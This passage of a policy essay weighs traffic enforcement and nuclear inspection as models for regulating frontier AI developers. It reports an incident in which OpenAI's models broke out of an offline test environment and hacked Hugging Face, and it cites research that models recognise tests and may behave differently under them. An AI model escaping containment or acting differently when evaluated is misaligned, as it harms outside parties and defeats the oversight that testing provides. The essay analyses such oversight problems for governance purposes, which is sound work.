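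The Court held, by eight votes to one, that this was not enough even to obtain the records. To win, a defendant must prove that the policy had both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose. He must show that the authorities could have prosecuted similar people of another race and did not. He must also show that officials acted because of his race, not merely that they knew their policy would fall more heavily on one group. To see the government's files, he needs some evidence of both effect and purpose, including a credible showing that similar people of another race were not prosecuted. The list of 24 cases failed because it named no white dealers whom prosecutors had passed over.

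Claims of selective enforcement rarely succeed, largely because the government holds most of the evidence. Police usually keep no record of the speeding cars they ignored, so a driver can seldom identify a similar driver who was not stopped. Courts also presume that prosecutors act properly, and they are reluctant to supervise how officials use limited staff. Statistics about a whole police force may be weak evidence of why one officer made one stop. A driver in Florida would have needed an analysis like Goncalves and Mello's of the officer who stopped him, and even that would have been an estimate. Since 2015, some federal appeals courts have made it easier to obtain records when the complaint is about police rather than prosecutors, but the claimant must still prove both discriminatory effect and discriminatory purpose.

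A defence of selective enforcement succeeds only if the defendant was chosen for a reason the Constitution forbids, such as race, religion or the exercise of a protected right. It is not enough that others did the same and went unpunished. This requirement is a serious obstacle for a company that complains of being singled out, as OpenAI has in California.

### Cameras as a remedy

If drivers can't challenge an officer's discretion afterwards, a government can try to remove that discretion by using speed cameras. A camera measures every passing car the same way, regardless of the driver's race or whether he is likely to contest the ticket. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that well-placed cameras could reduce selective enforcement.

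*The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (Xu, Smart and colleagues, 2024) used cellphone location data to estimate the racial mix of drivers on particular Chicago roads. Camera tickets matched that mix more closely than police stops did. On roads where half the drivers were Black, 70 percent of police stops were of Black drivers, according to Planetizen's *Chicago Speed Cameras More Equitable Than Police*.

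Cameras still ticketed Black drivers slightly more often than their share of traffic would predict. UIC Today's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras* quotes one of the researchers, who said the reason is unclear but drivers' ages might play a part. The comparison between police stops and camera tickets is also imperfect, because the study took drivers' race from police reports for stops but inferred it from the neighbourhood of their mailing address for tickets.

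Officials still have to decide where to put speed cameras and how far over the limit a car must be to trigger a fine. A city that put all its cameras in poor neighbourhoods would be enforcing the law selectively, even if every camera were perfectly accurate. But camera locations are public and anyone can compare them with crash records, so they are far easier to scrutinise than an officer's reasons for stopping one car.

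The security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Jon Penney raise deeper objections in *AI and Microdirectives* (2023). They imagine AI systems that interpret the law, tell each person what to do in real time and report anyone who disobeys. People could not understand such a system well enough to challenge it. They cite breathalysers as an example. American courts have found serious flaws in the devices, but manufacturers and courts have often refused to let defendants examine the software. Enforcement on this scale would also require constant surveillance, and Penney's research suggests that personal legal warnings from an authority make people afraid to speak or act freely.

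Most of these objections apply only weakly to speed cameras, which compare a car's speed with the posted limit. One that does apply is that the car's owner has to prove his innocence, because the ticket usually goes to him and he must pay or name the driver. The objections are much stronger where a rule calls for judgement, as a ban on reckless driving does, because a machine would have to interpret the law as well as measure conduct.

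Discretion also corrects for badly written rules. Newly Possible's *Ideal enforcement* distinguishes perfect enforcement, which punishes every violation, from ideal enforcement, which produces the best result for society. A driver who crosses a double yellow line to avoid a fallen cyclist has broken a rule, but no sensible officer would fine him. Authorities set many American speed limits so that about 15 percent of drivers will exceed them. Automated enforcement would also make it unclear what counts as one offence. A driver who speeds for two periods of 20 minutes within an hour could owe one, two or forty fines.

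A government that automates enforcement therefore has to write down the exceptions that officers used to make on the spot. New Jersey's law lists when drivers may cross the double yellow line, and some states begin enforcement only at a set margin above the speed limit. This margin is the same for every driver, whereas the Florida discount depended on which officer made the stop and, for some officers, on the driver's race.

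## Where the traffic comparison fits AI development and where it fails

Altman and Pachocki (2026), who run OpenAI's business and research, compare AI with the car in a footnote to *Built for broad benefit*. They write that cars became broadly beneficial only because societies built systems around them, such as seat belts, traffic laws, driving licences, crash tests and roads, and that the goal wasn't to stop people from driving. They want societies to build similar systems for AI. They call this "resilience", meaning all the organisations and systems that help a society withstand disruption by AI and recover from it.

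Their list mixes rules for drivers, such as traffic laws and licences, with rules for manufacturers, such as crash tests. A frontier developer is more like a carmaker than a driver, since it makes something that millions of other people use. In the same plan, Altman and Pachocki also call for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when safety work falls behind, a power that traffic police don't have over carmakers.

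The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports on the state's lawsuit over a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of an offline test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. A carmaker can crash prototypes on a closed track without hurting anyone outside it, but a test of a frontier model can harm outsiders before the model has any customers. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* describes research by Maas, who warns that treating AI as a consumer product can draw attention away from the risks of developing it. The traffic comparison has the same weakness if it covers only cars already on the road.

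Imbue's *Towards guardrails, not guidelines*, a policy essay from an AI company, uses the history of the car to argue that society should control a new technology instead of leaving it to the manufacturers. The first American speed limit dated from 1901, but fines alone did not restrain drivers, and road deaths more than tripled between 1915 and 1925. Governments spent decades adding driver education, signals and other rules, and seat belts entered the federal standard only in the 1960s. The essay also gives an example of a bad rule, an 1865 British law that required a man to walk in front of every self-propelled vehicle waving a red flag. The law held back the country's car industry for years.

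Carmakers sometimes fought the people who wanted safer cars. Third Bit's *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026) recalls that when the lawyer Ralph Nader accused General Motors in 1965 of selling cars it knew to be dangerous, the company hired private detectives to look for dirt on him. Persuasion's *The Case for AI Regulation* credits legal liability with bringing seat belts and airbags to cars, and proposes similar liability for AI companies and compulsory independent testing before release. The Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* argues nearly the opposite, that governments should base rules on real-world results rather than feared harms.

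OpenAI now asks for binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety requirements for the "handful" of laboratories building the most capable systems. He wants Congress to start with imperfect rules and strengthen them as the technology changes. Road rules developed in roughly this way, through experience, but many people died in the early years.

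### Laws that people break

Drivers break speed limits every day, and few people conclude that speed limits are pointless. In *Every law is unenforceable*, Kotsko uses this reasoning to defend a near-total ban on students' use of AI at Berkeley's law school against a critic who called it unrealistic and unenforceable. He replies that no law stops every violation. Drunk driving is almost inevitable where people depend on cars, yet nobody proposes to legalise it and tell everyone else to drive more defensively.

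Kotsko also explains that a school's rule against using AI has effects even when many violators escape. Students who use AI have to hide it, so they can't treat it as normal, and some may feel ashamed. Everyone also learns from the rule what the school considers wrong. Rules on AI development could have similar effects, and violating them would be harder to hide than a student's use of AI at home. A company that secretly trained a forbidden model could not openly sell it or recruit people to work on it, and any employee who knew might report the company.

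The opposite view is that a law protects nobody if a single violation is enough to cause a catastrophe, even if everyone else obeys. Its supporters accept that only large companies can train frontier models today. But they argue that training is getting cheaper and freely downloadable models are improving, so an individual might eventually build a dangerous system on a personal computer. They expect somebody to try if there is enough money and power to gain.

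Costs have been falling fast enough to take this objection seriously. Ball (2025) estimated in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a given capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. If that continued, a capability that cost $1 billion to build would cost about $1 million three years later. But the objection also assumes that nobody would detect the system in time and that defences would fail against it, neither of which follows from falling costs.

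Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan accept part of the objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They think rivals can match frontier capabilities within months, so restricting access gains little time. A policy that depends on one chokepoint could also fail if a technical breakthrough made training much cheaper. They propose making society better able to survive violations, such as by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals find weaknesses in their software. These defences work regardless of who broke the law, just as a seat belt protects a passenger regardless of who caused the crash.

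Dean Ball distrusts borrowing rules for AI from cars, aircraft or nuclear weapons. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Putting Private AI Governance into Action* (2025), he argues that these analogies "constrain our imaginations", partly because AI could itself become a tool of government. For example, inspectors might use it to search a developer's records or test its models. Ball doesn't reject all analogies, but his criticism is a good reason to examine each property of road traffic separately, since some may apply to AI even if others don't.

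### Few developers, all known

The strongest reason to expect AI to be easier to police than traffic is that there are few frontier developers. Police can check only a small sample of millions of journeys, and much of the unfairness of traffic enforcement comes from how they choose it. An AI oversight body could examine every leading developer in its country. Ball's framework therefore describes frontier development as "relatively legible to the law", meaning officials can see whom they have to regulate without a huge expansion of government.

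A regulator of ten AI companies would still have trouble learning what works. Researchers could measure the effect of Oregon's trooper layoffs because the state had thousands of crashes to count. If two of the companies had an accident one year and one did the next, nobody could tell whether enforcement had improved.

Each company also matters far more to the government than any one driver does. According to the Los Angeles Times, California attracted $366 billion of industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. A traffic department can fine any driver without worrying about its budget. Dependence on a company gives officials a reason to hesitate, though enforcement is still possible, as California showed when it sued OpenAI.

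Few developers can build today's most capable systems, but that may change. Ball limits his proposal to the frontier because he thinks officials could not monitor the many smaller developers who will later acquire the same capabilities. Even for the frontier, he hopes for only "a modicum of order".

### Seeing and judging a violation

A police officer can measure a car's speed without asking the driver, but AI development happens inside company networks and data centres, and the developer holds most of the evidence. California's attorney general could learn of the July incident because it had an outside victim. His office said the full scale of the problem was unclear because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. It asked the public to come forward with information.

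Lehane would require companies to tell an organisation promptly when their models break through its security and reach protected systems or confidential information. That would help victims, but it would not cover a model that misbehaved entirely within the developer's own network. He also supports federal reporting of other serious incidents, though OpenAI is still working out which ones the rules should include. All such reporting depends on companies noticing what their models do, and they have no equivalent of the speedometer that shows a driver he is speeding.

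The comparison fits even less well for the limit itself. A sign tells the driver the maximum speed, and the officer measures speed in the same unit. In Hyperdimensional's *On Private Governance*, Ball argues that nobody yet knows how to formally evaluate the safety or reliability of AI systems. He adds that people can state the goals of AI policy only in the vaguest terms, so it is premature to write firm rules to achieve them.

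Developers admit that AI development has no equivalent of a speed limit. OpenAI's older statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* called for public standards on when a company should stop a training run. In September 2026 Lehane was still asking governments to agree when development should slow or stop, and to find common ways to measure progress towards AI that improves itself.

A compute threshold is as clear as a speed limit, but it is based on the size of a training run, which is only an indirect measure of danger. A duty to take reasonable care covers the danger better, though a court would have to decide what was reasonable. Traffic law has the same division between speeding, which a camera can detect, and reckless driving, which requires judgment. The most important rules for AI development are probably closer to the rule against reckless driving.

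Judging recklessness takes more expertise in AI development than in driving. Most adults, including police officers and judges, know from experience what careless driving looks like. Few people can tell whether a developer tested a model properly, and many of those people work for the developers. Ball notes that regulators in technical fields find it hard not to defer to the companies they oversee, because the companies know so much more. Government pay scales and slow hiring make the shortage of experts worse. Still, by most accounts the British and American AI safety institutes had recruited capable staff by early 2025. Ball expects private oversight bodies to adopt new technology faster than government would, but he sees the shortage as a problem for them too.

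### Harm and learning from accidents

Car crashes kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States, according to *Friday Notes, June 5, 2026* (Levine, 2026). Nearly all of these crashes kill only a few people, so no driver can cause more than a tiny fraction of the year's deaths.

AI can multiply the effects of one company's decision. Ball imagines a model that enables 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law applied only to people who used the model, police would have to investigate 10,000 cases, and the developer might have no duty to prevent more. A rule on the developer could address all of them at once. Because the effects multiply, a single failure by the developer is also much more serious than a single speeding offence.

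Governments also learned from frequent small accidents which road rules worked. This learning seems to have been slow. In Imbue's history, more than sixty years passed between the first American speed limit and a federal standard that included seat belts. Zaremba similarly argues in *Resilience in the age of AI* that societies took millennia to make fire safe and decades to make electricity safe, but have years to make AI safe. He works with OpenAI's charitable foundation and supports the comparison with older technologies, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

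Some AI risks do produce small accidents first. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" and promised better isolation for its tests and quicker intervention when models misbehave. Computer security has recovered from early disasters. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that when internet worms first spread, teenagers could bring down major websites. Companies responded with better patching, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the transition as painful, but it did not require restricting access to computers.

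Learning from accidents works when the next accident resembles the last and leaves people able to respond. Cars built in 1926 crashed in much the same way as those built in 1925, but a new AI model may have abilities its predecessor lacked, so a precaution that would have stopped the July attack might not stop a later one. An engineered disease could kill a great many people the first time one is released. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that a biological attack still requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can strengthen controls on these now. If they are right, society will have more chances to learn from AI accidents than AI's critics fear.

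### Fines, relocation and permission

A fine can deter a driver because it is large compared with what he gains by speeding, but an AI developer may gain much more by breaking a rule than it would lose to any fine.

In this invented example, a developer earns $2 billion a month, and a new model will increase that by 10 percent. By skipping a compulsory safety test, the company can release the model a month early and earn an extra $200 million. It thinks it has a 1 in 4 chance of being caught and fined $20 million.

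With a 25% chance of a $20 million fine, the company's expected penalty is $5 million, one fortieth of its $200 million gain. To deter the company, the fine would have to exceed $800 million. If running the model took half of the extra revenue, a fine above $400 million would be enough. The company's fine is a tenth of its gain, while a driver who risks a $200 ticket to save time worth $5 faces a fine 40 times his gain.

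The calculation leaves out lawsuits and lost customers, which could deter a company when a fine would not. It also leaves out some of the benefits of being early. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes a cycle in which better models bring more users and revenue, and the revenue pays for the computing power to build the next model. If rivals catch up within months, as Kapoor and Narayanan believe, a single month could be a large part of a company's lead.

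An authority could instead order the company to keep the model off the market. With the same 1 in 4 chance of being caught, an order lasting more than four months would make the company lose more time on average than the one month it gained, assuming each month is worth about the same. Officials would not need to know how much money a month was worth, but they would need the power to issue the order and enough evidence to defend it in court.

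A company can also try to escape regulation by moving. A driver can avoid a country's speed limits only by not driving there, but a developer might train its models abroad and keep selling to customers at home. Lehane says a federal framework should avoid "driving innovation overseas", a common warning from companies facing regulation. Moving would be expensive, since the company would have to relocate staff and find computing power elsewhere. The government could still set conditions for selling the model, but it would have much less control over testing and internal use in another country.

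Traffic authorities' most important power is to suspend the licence of a driver who can afford every ticket. American developers need no licence to train a frontier model, so a state can sue or fine them but has no licence to suspend.

Kapoor and Narayanan think a licensing system for AI would give governments too much power over what people may build and publish. To keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, officials would have to restrict downloadable models, decide which new ones companies could release, and tighten these controls as the technology improved. Kapoor and Narayanan compare this with the American government's attempt to control encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping. Their objection is that licensing would reduce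 liberty, which leaves open whether licensing would work for a time.

Ball proposes a voluntary arrangement that would still give developers something to lose. Private bodies, which the government would authorise and supervise, would certify companies that met a high standard of care. Certified companies would be protected from lawsuits over harm customers caused by misusing their models. A company that lost its certificate would presumably lose that protection too. New York's diplomats, though immune from prosecution, changed how they parked once they stood to lose their special number plates. The threat of losing a certificate could have a similar effect if developers valued the legal protection more than what they gained by breaking the rules.

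### Ten developers over ten years

**Illustration 2: nearly perfect compliance.** If ten developers each have a 99 percent chance of obeying a safety rule in any given year, independently of each other and of earlier years, there are 100 chances for a breach over ten years. The chance that nobody breaks the rule is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one breach is about 63 percent.

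In the illustration, the ten developers would commit an average of one breach between them in a decade, which would be an excellent record for drivers. Even during Germany's nationwide speed checks in 2014, about 3 percent of drivers were speeding. A single traffic offence would also almost certainly end without a crash. Traffic authorities care about the total number of deaths and injuries, so good behaviour by most drivers makes up for a few offences.

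If a breach by one frontier developer could kill thousands of people, the other nine developers' compliance would not make up for it. The chance of even one breach then matters more than the average compliance rate. How much it matters depends on how often a breach leads to catastrophe. The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years, with the same ten developers and the same assumption of independence.

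| Chance that a breach causes a catastrophe | 90% yearly compliance | 99% yearly compliance | 99.9% yearly compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

If every breach causes a catastrophe, the single-violation objection is nearly right, because even 99 percent compliance leaves the world more likely than not to suffer one. If only 1 breach in 100 causes one, Kotsko's view of imperfect laws holds up much better. Raising yearly compliance from 90 to 99 percent then reduces the risk of catastrophe from 9.5 percent to 1 percent, although developers will probably still break the rule at some point. Defences that lower the chance of a breach causing a catastrophe from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 reduce the risk as much as cutting the number of breaches by nine tenths.

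Nobody knows how likely a breach is to cause a catastrophe, and the probability must vary from rule to rule. Filing a report late, for example, doesn't carry the same risk as training a dangerous model without security. Even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe might be far too high if the catastrophe could kill millions of people.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because competition could push several developers to cut corners at the same time. In the extreme case, where all ten obey or break the rule together each year, the chance of any breach over the decade falls from 63 percent to about 10 percent, but a breach would involve all ten developers at once.

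The risk of a breach also grows with the number of developers. If cheaper training raised that number from 10 to 100, and breaches were independent, each developer would need a yearly compliance rate of 99.9 percent to keep the chance of at least one breach during the decade at 63 percent. At 99 percent compliance, at least one breach would be practically certain.

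## Nuclear inspection as a model for AI

If one violator can cause a catastrophe, a rule needs far better compliance than traffic law gets. Governments faced this problem with nuclear weapons, and in 1957 they founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that people who propose international control of AI cite this regime as a model more often than any other.

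Most of the agency's work is done under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Under it, nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them and to accept inspection, in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons kept them.

### How safeguards work

The agency checks these promises through inspections and accounting, together called safeguards. Each state first declares its nuclear facilities and the uranium and plutonium in them, and reports later changes. Inspectors then compare these records with the actual material.

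Suppose a plant starts the year with a stock *B*, receives *R*, ships out *S* and has a measured stock *E* at the end. The material unaccounted for is:

*M* = *B* + *R* − *S* − *E*

With perfect measurement and no theft, *M*, the missing amount, would be zero. In practice, measurements are imprecise and some material sticks to pipes, so the agency asks whether the missing amount could be enough for a bomb, using 8 kilograms of plutonium as its benchmark. If a plant handles 800 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the error alone could be 8 kilograms, so accounting can't rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb.

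Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. The seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and the cameras record what happens in storage areas. These devices don't stop a theft, but they make it more likely that inspectors will learn of one before a state can build a weapon. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths, which laboratories test for microscopic particles of uranium. The laboratories can measure how enriched the uranium is, and they can often find particles even after a building has been cleaned.

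Most of these methods work best at places a state has declared. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, under which states also report on uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and some research that uses no nuclear material. It also lets inspectors visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice. But the protocol is voluntary, and Rost notes that the states that cause the most concern can decline it.

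The inspectors cannot punish anyone. They report to the agency's Board of Governors, which can find a state in breach and refer it to the United Nations Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. Those members are the same five countries that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons.

### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Inspectors failed to detect a secret enrichment programme that Iraq ran during the 1980s. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, where part of the programme was located. They were checking what Iraq declared, which did not include the programme. The IAEA discovered the programme's extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. This experience led the agency to adopt environmental sampling and the Additional Protocol.

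After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they dismantled Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. In early 2003 they reported no evidence that Iraq had revived it. The United States and its allies invaded anyway and found no active programme. By then the inspectors had the access they needed, but the governments with the power to act did not rely on their findings.

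North Korea's case was mainly a failure of punishment. When inspections began in 1992, North Korea claimed to have separated a small amount of plutonium once, but samples indicated that it had done so several times. It refused to let inspectors into two waste sites, and the Board referred it to the Security Council in 1993. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production but collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and, in 2003, left the NPT, which allows any member to withdraw on 90 days' notice. It tested a bomb in 2006. Heavy sanctions since then have not made it give up its weapons.

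Detection and enforcement both failed in Iran. It hid enrichment work from the International Atomic Energy Agency for about 18 years, until an exile group drew attention to a plant at Natanz in 2002. Inspectors then found traces of highly enriched uranium and reconstructed much of what Iran had done, but the agency's Board did not send the case to the Security Council until 2006. Sanctions and a 2015 agreement restrained the programme for a time. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded its limits. In June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attack later that month.

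Rost graded several oversight regimes and rated nuclear safeguards as strong on holding states to account but strained on correcting their conduct. The grades are one person's judgement, though these three cases support them. Detection improved after Iraq, but punishment still depends on what the most powerful states want.

A fair assessment should also count the countries that never built a bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Inspectors deserve only some of the credit, because alliances and American pressure also persuaded governments not to build one.

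An AI agency that relied on the Security Council would have even less power over the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, because either government could veto a penalty against itself.

### Would inspectors have anything to see?

In his June 2026 paper, Koonin, a physicist and former American energy official, argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails on the most important points. He thinks inspectors would find nothing distinctive to inspect, governments would abandon an agreement that became costly, and the public would not give up the benefits of AI for long.

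Koonin begins with physical evidence, and thinks AI leaves no traces comparable to those of nuclear or biological weapons. Nuclear weapons require special materials and large plants, which satellites, air samples and seismic instruments can help reveal. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but a company that makes synthetic DNA might notice an order for a dangerous sequence, and a government might vaccinate its own people before an attack. By contrast, AI chips are on sale, researchers publish their methods, and Koonin writes that a determined developer needs only "a credit card and a cloud account". A data centre training a dangerous model looks from outside like one forecasting the weather, and anyone can copy the finished weights in seconds.

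That may be enough for a small model, but not for a frontier one. A large training run takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and most countries don't have them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's computing performance in clusters of GPUs, the chips most used for AI, and China about 15 percent. Another study it cites found public cloud centres offering GPUs in only 30 countries. A supplier would notice a customer trying to rent 100,000 GPUs.

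Koonin is more convincing when he says that finding a data centre doesn't show what it is being used for, although engineers are working on ways to check. Stolen model weights, unlike stolen plutonium, can also be copied as many times as the thief likes. And as training becomes cheaper, many more people may be able to develop capabilities that now require a huge data centre. So Koonin's claim is too strong for today's frontier models, but in a few years it could become true of models with the same capabilities.

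### Would governments keep the agreement?

A treaty might not last even if inspectors could verify compliance. Koonin argues that countries comply with treaties only while doing so is easy. His main example is climate policy. Governments made commitments at Kyoto and Paris, then withdrew, revised their targets or let emissions rise, because the burden fell on particular people immediately while the benefits were distant and widely shared. He expects AI to be harder to govern by treaty because it also brings military power. He also thinks authoritarian states could cheat in secret while democracies complied openly, so a treaty would mainly restrain the countries that worry him least.

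His argument that there is an imbalance between democracies and authoritarian states depends on his earlier claim about detection. If inspectors could check Chinese and American data centres equally well, China could not cheat so easily. The disadvantage of complying is also not fixed, because a treaty can make staying out less attractive.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as CFCs, did this through trade. Its members had to stop importing the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop exporting to them. They also restricted imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country could stay out and keep making CFCs, but it had fewer countries to sell to each time another joined.

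In an invented example, staying out is worth $100 million a year to a country, and each member's trade restrictions cost that country $5 million. The country stays out when there are 10 members, because it loses only $50 million, but joins when there are 30, because it would lose $150 million. Its own restrictions then make staying out more expensive for the next country.

By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the Montreal Protocol, and countries have now phased out almost 99 percent of the chemicals it controls. Trade restrictions helped, but companies could also develop substitutes, and developing countries received extra time, as well as money from richer countries. China and India joined only after members had agreed to set up a fund to provide that money. Scientists can also detect CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of one CFC, and other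 researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, after which emissions soon fell.

Governments could try something similar for AI by refusing to sell chips or cloud services to countries outside an agreement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes one such proposal, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace". Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely and restrict supplies to countries that refused to take part.

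This might persuade a country that depended on members for its computing power. It would be much less effective against the United States, which has the most computing power and whose companies design most of the advanced chips. China is more exposed because it still buys some Nvidia chips under American licences, but it has its own AI developers and chip industry. Frontier AI also lacks a harmless substitute like those that replaced CFCs. The Montreal Protocol shows that countries don't always abandon costly restraints, but a frontier AI treaty would lack several things that made the protocol work.

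### Would the public accept restraint?

Koonin also thinks restraint would fail in domestic politics. Nuclear weapons have few civilian supporters because their main use is mass destruction. AI already helps doctors, farmers and programmers, and he doubts any government could deny them better versions indefinitely. He doesn't expect public unease about AI to change this, because he thinks people mostly object to the energy it consumes and to how others use it in areas such as hiring and policing, and few object to the United States leading its development.

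The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) also had to deal with a useful technology. Nuclear reactors generate electricity and produce medical isotopes, and the treaty lets countries have them under inspection. An AI agreement could likewise leave existing models in use in hospitals and on farms and restrict only the training of more dangerous ones. Patients would keep the tools they have but lose improvements nobody has built yet. That loss could be great, but it is harder to campaign about than the loss of existing tools.

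American politics has also changed since Koonin wrote. CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the head of Anthropic called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI publicly agreed. Two months later the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Voter surveys suggest that concern about AI and data centres contributed to the result, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Some of those voters were probably objecting to electricity bills or new buildings, as Koonin would expect. One election also can't show whether people would accept restraint for decades.

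Koonin would seek agreements on a few uses of AI with severe risks and limited benefits, rather than a general treaty. His examples are weapons that kill without meaningful human control, AI that helps design biological or chemical weapons, and AI attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. His template is the screening of DNA orders, which works because customers order a physical product from a limited number of suppliers. A model that designs pathogens is software, so inspectors would have difficulty finding it, an objection Koonin also raises against a broader treaty.

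### Counting centrifuges and judging models

Even with access to every data centre, inspectors might not understand what they found. Rost points out that nuclear inspectors don't need to be as capable as the people they inspect. Most could not build a centrifuge, but they can count centrifuges and measure isotopes. He argues that judging what an AI model can do, however, requires ability comparable to the model's. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but they can't prove that it lacks one. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and research Rost cites found that they could recognise tests with up to 80 percent accuracy.

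Testing can miss a dangerous behavior even if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 of every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who runs 500 independent tests has a 61 percent chance (0.999^500) of never seeing it. Reducing that chance to 5 percent would take about 3,000 tests, and the evaluator would still have to test for the right behavior.

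Rost slightly overstates the contrast. Nuclear inspectors couldn't prove the absence of a secret programme in Iraq during the 1980s either, and they later needed weapons specialists to interpret Iraqi bomb designs. Judging a result can also be easier than producing it. An evaluator who couldn't break into a protected computer can still see whether a model has done so.

The more important difference is that a bomb requires a minimum amount of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. If inspectors know how much a country has, they can estimate the maximum number of bombs it could have made. Training compute is the nearest equivalent for AI, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do. Inspectors could enforce a limit on compute without judging capabilities, though some dangerous models might fall below the limit.

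### Where scholars of the nuclear comparison agree

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI and found general agreement that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has so many civilian uses, although its military uses could cause one. Most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" also stress the model's limits, including the agency's own trouble with enforcement, the speed of AI development and the large role of private companies. They also note that governments do not agree about the dangers of AI the way they agreed about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

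The review covers only works that made recommendations for AI from nuclear history, so it was less likely to include people who thought the comparison useless. The doubts about copying the IAEA carry more weight because they come from people who had looked to nuclear history for lessons.

Many of the writers would control computing chips instead, because chips are physical objects and software is not. Baker, in a 2023 paper, thinks governments could reduce the verification problem to a level already managed in nuclear arms control, if they concentrated on hardware and developed the methods early. Others are less hopeful, because chips aren't radioactive and so are harder to detect than uranium, and because controlling chips does little about a model whose weights are already public.

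Several of the works discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, which the Soviet Union rejected. Boudreaux and colleagues concluded in 2025 that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve America's lead. They argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and each wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. This is a problem for Koonin, who treats keeping the United States at the frontier of AI as a policy goal in itself, because China would have little reason to join an agreement designed to keep it behind.

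### Proposals for an international body

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by Stubb's office. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries signed it, as did the president of the European Commission. The call asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments would coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.

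The signatories also asked members of the United Nations to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the idea, as WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports.

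The call is not binding and does not define the thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States and China were not among the first signatories. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that the day after the launch, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

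Canada, which signed the call, has also proposed a Technology Stability Board, modeled on the Financial Stability Board, an international group that monitors the financial system and makes recommendations. The Financial Stability Board has no power to inspect banks or bind governments, which is partly why leaders could create it in 2009 without negotiating a treaty. But Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the new board would evaluate models before release to check that they were "aligned" with their intended purpose, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The board could do this only if companies submitted their models voluntarily or governments required them to by law.

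Solomon had discussed the board with other G7 governments by late September. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that on 3 December he called it urgent but did not confirm that it would go ahead. Uuk describes an open letter in which European campaigners and researchers ask the European Union to support the board. The EU is seeking a global agreement of its own through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and hopes the American election results will make one easier to reach.

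### The US-China dialogue

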